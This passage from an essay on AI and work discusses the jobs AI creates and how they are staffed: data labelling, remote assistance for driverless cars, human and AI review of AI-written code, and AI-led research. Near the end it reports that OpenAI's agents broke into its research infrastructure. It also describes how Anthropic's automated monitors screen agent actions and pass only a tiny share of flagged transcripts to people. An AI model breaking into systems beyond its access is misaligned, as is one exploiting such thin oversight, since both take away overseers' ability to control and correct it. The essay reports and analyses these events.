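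Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI, charged on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. At a 10 per cent rate, a company would pay 10 cents on every dollar's worth of tokens it sold for final use. The tax could pay for public services if revenue from wage taxes disappeared. But it would not restore people's leverage, and it would make the government more dependent on AI for its income.

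Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with these forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise work around new technology and cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control. As machines took over manual labour, many factory workers moved into operating and monitoring them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a growing share of human work will similarly consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

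If they are right, supervising AI would create a new dependence on people on a very large scale. A company that could not safely run its AI without supervisors would have to bargain with them. But a supervisor who almost always approves what the AI proposes adds little and may lose the skill to notice a rare mistake, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. One person might also supervise a great many systems.

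Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely, so companies that insisted on close supervision would lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want control because they have little use for AI that nobody can control. Both could be right about different industries, because a mistake in an advertisement does less harm than a mistake in a nuclear plant. AI may also become good at checking the work of other AI systems.

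Governments could also require human supervisors by law. That might keep people in those jobs even after AI became better at them, but their position would then depend on a law that the government could repeal.

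## Who fills the roles AI has created so far

If AI can fill the roles that automation creates, it should already be taking over some of the jobs that appeared with AI. In these jobs, people label the examples that AI systems learn from, help driverless cars that get stuck, check AI-written code, direct AI research and wire data centres. Most of these jobs needed less human work per unit of output by late 2026 than a year or two earlier. But output was growing so fast that several of them probably employed more people than before.

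### Labelling and grading

An AI model learns partly from examples that people have labelled. For instance, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in street photographs, or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. ChatGPT depended heavily on this kind of work. Sims points out in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that the people who did it often earned as little as $15 an hour with no benefits.

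Nobody has a good count of labellers, because most are contractors who may work for an afternoon or a year. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, has claimed about 240,000 contributors on its Remotasks platform. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade difficult examples, said in late 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average.

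Some layoffs in this business may have had causes other than AI. Scale AI dismissed 200 employees and stopped using 500 contractors in July 2025, just after Meta had bought almost half the company and while some of Meta's competitors were taking their business elsewhere. Better AI is a more likely cause of the cuts at Elon Musk's company xAI, which dismissed about 500 of its roughly 1,500 labellers that September and said it would hire many more specialists, because people without special knowledge can find little to correct once a chatbot answers ordinary questions well.

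AI models have also been grading other models for several years. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a model a list of principles and had it judge which of two answers was less harmful. People still judged which answers were more helpful. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly, so training needs no grader.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each trusted AI with grading that would probably have required a large team of people a few years earlier. Anthropic had Claude judge thousands of tasks to measure how much of the company's research Claude was doing. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had succeeded at what researchers asked of them.

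Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer and check that the AI grader's scores match. But a few people can write a standard that a model then applies a million times. Labellers also have an unusual weakness in a dispute, because stopping work can delay the next model but cannot undo what the current one has learned from them.

### Helping driverless cars

A driverless taxi may request advice from a person when it meets a blocked lane or unexpected roadworks. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* gives the fleet size as 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent on duty. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night would take about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

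Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo had more than twice as many cars per remote assistant in 2026, although the companies may count assistants differently. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

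The figure of 1.5 workers isn't comparable with Waymo's 70 agents because it also covered other kinds of support. Comparing them would be like counting only the pilots in a Predator drone's crew. Waymo also needs depot workers to clean up after passengers. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* (King, 2026) describes the mess, and *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) includes an interview with one of these workers. Taxi drivers used to prevent some of this mess and clean up the rest, so removing them created a job at the depot.

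Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). At the February ratio, it would have needed about 100 agents on duty. A fleet five times as large would need about 500 on duty, or roughly 2,000 employees, unless the cars needed help less often. By comparison, a conventional taxi company would need more than 20,000 drivers to have that many cars on the road at once.

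Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its software resolves most of its cars' requests for help before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The software can also reject a human agent's advice.

The agents can be more important than they seem on an ordinary day. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In an update quoted by Stanford CIS, the company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the replies. Some robotaxis blocked others. Passengers might barely notice a strike by the agents on a quiet day, but a strike during a power cut like this one could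 do a lot of harm.

Waymo could also get around a local strike, because it designed its four assistance centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, to cover for one another. About half the agents on duty are in the Philippines. Markey objected to this on safety grounds, and The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that he also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad. Akst's remark that the new job goes to somebody else applies here, where that person is often in another country.

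Some of the work has stayed in the United States. Waymo's most experienced agents belong to an American team that deals with police, collisions and towing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who found an unresponsive Waymo in the way during an emergency. He scanned a code on the car to reach the company's specialists, got into the front seat and, with their help, drove it into a garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes.

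Other companies use people more intensively. According to Changing Lanes, the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide have staff who can drive a car remotely. In February 2026 Tesla still had a human monitor in each of its robotaxis, which saved no labour. Tesla's monitors and Waymo's agents both fill new roles, but a company would normally hope to remove the monitors as soon as it trusted the car.

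### Checking code that AI has written

The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, and many now tell AI systems what code to write and then check the results. Checking other people's code was already part of the job, since at most software companies a developer submits each set of changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it joins the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this arrangement at one medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company marked about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

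The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. The requests also became larger, so developers probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

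The company did not respond by employing fewer developers. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, which implies that the number of people submitting them grew by about half.

Reviewers could not keep up. Although their number grew by about half, each had roughly twice as many pull requests to handle. The company handed much of the work to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
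|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review including a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Any review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages make the decline in human review look larger than it was. Human effort per change fell by nearly half, but total human effort rose. There were about three times as many pull requests, so the number that received a written comment from a person must have risen by around two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

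He and colleagues conclude that human attention became the bottleneck. A similar bottleneck strengthened the millwrights' position when British industry wanted more machines than they could build. The reviewers probably had less time to benefit, because AI reviews overtook human ones within months of the June 2025 target. Nasmyth's customers had needed years to buy and install enough planing machines to overtake skilled metalworkers.

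The company could do this partly because developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and his colleagues warn that these measures can miss serious faults and code that will be hard to maintain. They also chose a company with almost ideal conditions for using AI, including no limit on spending, so other companies may be slower to follow.

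There are signs of the same change in the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Human reviewers came to leave fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. A group the paper calls "fleet operators" had the lowest review rates, below 30 per cent.

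Human review has become a constraint at Anthropic too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports the company's claim that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much as before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company compared the result to Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a change takes six hours to write and two to review, writing it instantly makes the process only four times as fast. Any further gain has to come from the review, so the company has a strong reason to automate that as well.

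### One engineer and a rewritten program

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun unstable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. He spent three hours discussing the approach with Claude before it wrote any code, then completed the translation using about 50 AI workflows.

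Sumner said that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had run on the Rust version of Bun since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a then-unreleased version of Bun, which supports the claim.

Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a model before its release. Translating a program into another language is also an unusually good task for AI, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. An engineer designing something new has no existing program to work from.

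No team had been doing this work, so the one engineer did not replace a team. Sumner thought that a year without improvements for users was unrealistic, and he had planned to deal with the errors by tightening the rules for writing Zig. AI made a new piece of work practical, as power looms and drones had done, but this time the machine did almost all of the extra work.

### Directing AI research

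Few people work on AI research at the leading companies, thousands at most. But if AI could do their jobs, it might then learn other new jobs faster than people could. Anthropic and OpenAI each published their own measurements of this in September 2026, and both sell the systems they measured.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the scale Anthropic used, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3, AI collaborates under close direction. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none had reached level 5.

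To calculate this, Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the second model may well do the same. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access, which might make such figures easier to check.

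OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents completed a substantial minority of these tasks without help. The report counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of rescue work, so we cannot tell how much labour the interventions took.

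By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An hour of agent time is not worth the same as an hour of a researcher's time, but the ratio shows how much agent work one person may now be directing. Planning still made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. According to OpenAI, people set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

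AI had already taken over one supporting role, helping researchers with experiments that would not run. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions for this, but attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked coding agents instead. One team stopped holding the sessions and went back to improving its systems. Helping colleagues with faulty software is much like repairing a machine, one of the jobs automation has usually left to people.

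The next generation of researchers may have trouble getting started. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* also reports that internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, newcomers might never get the practice their predecessors had, because AI would do the simpler experiments.

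METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

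That fits Anthropic's claim that nothing had reached level 5. A company that gets twice the progress from its researchers still needs them, and for now it probably loses more when one leaves. This could change quickly if agents learn to work without the interventions.

### Builders and technicians

AI also needs buildings, electricity and chips, and there is a shortage of workers to provide them. The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to grow by 9 per cent over ten years, about three times as fast as employment generally. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that the American construction industry would need to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026. The association has an interest in drawing attention to shortages, and its estimate covers all construction, including houses and roads.

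Chip plants have had similar difficulties. In 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by about a year because it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It proposed bringing in technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions objected, and that December the company and the unions agreed on training and safety. These workers could delay a project worth tens of billions of dollars, although TSMC was also looking for replacements.

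Most of this work existed before AI, which has only added to the demand for it. An electrician uses much the same skills to wire a data centre as to wire a hospital. Much of the demand ends when the building is finished. In early 2025 about 1,500 people were working on the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, but the plans provided for about 100 permanent jobs. Like wind turbine installers, the builders could delay new capacity but could not stop what was already running.

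The permanent staff could do more immediate damage, since they replace failed parts and look after the cooling. But they are few for the amount of computing they maintain, and the number of staff per unit of computing falls whenever the company installs faster chips, because a technician can look after a new rack about as easily as an old one. A large AI company can also move some work from one site to another.

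Robots have taken over parts of these jobs. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings by following a digital plan of the building, which spares electricians and pipefitters hours of overhead work. Electricians still have to pull the cables through, connect them and find any faults, which takes dexterity in cramped spaces that differ from one building to the next.

Robots do better in places built for them. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots since the early 2000s, in a factory that could run for up to 30 days without supervision. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot changing its own battery. That year, the American company Figure said one of its humanoid models had spent 11 months at a BMW plant, where it loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Figure also reported that the forearm failed most often,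 and its engineers redesigned it for the next model.

These are manufacturers' own accounts of their successes. Assembling a new robot from known parts in a known order is also easier than working out why an old one has stopped. Repair still looks like one of the harder jobs to automate, as it was in the railway depots of 1852. But if robots become cheap enough, owners may throw broken ones away instead of repairing them.

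### Why people still have these jobs

People do some of these jobs, such as wiring data centres, cleaning robotaxis and rescuing an agent that has gone wrong during a long task, because AI cannot do them, at least at a reasonable price. These jobs last until the technical problem is solved. Employers normally want to solve it and don't need anyone's permission to do so.

In other jobs, a person is there because of law, liability or caution. California requires driverless cars to have a communication link to a remote operator, so Waymo could not cut that link even if its cars never needed advice. After a crash, both the company and the police are likely to want a responsible person on the line. At OpenAI, people make the decisions about releasing models, although an AI could produce a recommendation.

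Human approval of code seems to be moving from one group to the other. At first, companies had no AI that could review code well. By 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was using such an AI on most pull requests, yet people still approved about half of all requests without writing a comment. Some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but other approvals may have served mainly to record that a named person had given them.

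Very little human work can satisfy a requirement for human oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most heavily used internal platform. Software checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, also by software, and passed about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people. Researchers also supervised their own agents, and these figures don't include that work.

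Caution can also create work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure, and it shut down its training service until it had added restrictions. For more than two weeks, most experiments on Astra, its newest class of models, tested safety and security improvements. In August it restricted Astra further. Within a week, the computing power allotted to Astra experiments fell by 59 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. If a law required close human supervision of only the most capable systems, companies might similarly move some work to systems the law did not cover.

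The table shows how the need for people in each role was changing by late 2026. Few of these roles have a reliable headcount, so most entries for total numbers are judgements based on how fast the work is growing.

| Role | Human work per unit of output | Total people needed | Main reason people still do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine labelling and grading | Falling | Probably falling | AI graders need people to set and check the standard |
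| Expert labelling | Unclear | Rising in 2025 | AI makes mistakes that only specialists notice |
| Advising driverless cars | Falling | Probably rising with the fleet | The cars still get confused, and some laws require a link to a person |
| Dealing with police and crashes | Unclear | Probably rising with the fleet | Liability and caution |
| Cleaning driverless cars | Little sign of change | Rising with the fleet | No cheap machine can do it |
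| Reviewing AI-written code | Falling | Rising at the company He and colleagues studied | Increasingly caution |
| Steering long AI research tasks | Probably falling | Unclear | Agents still go wrong |
| Setting research priorities and approving releases | Little sign of change | Small | Partly AI's limits, partly caution |
| Building data centres and chip plants | Falling slowly, if at all | Rising | Robots cannot do most of the work |
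| Maintaining data centres | Falling | Rising slowly | Robots cannot do most of the work |
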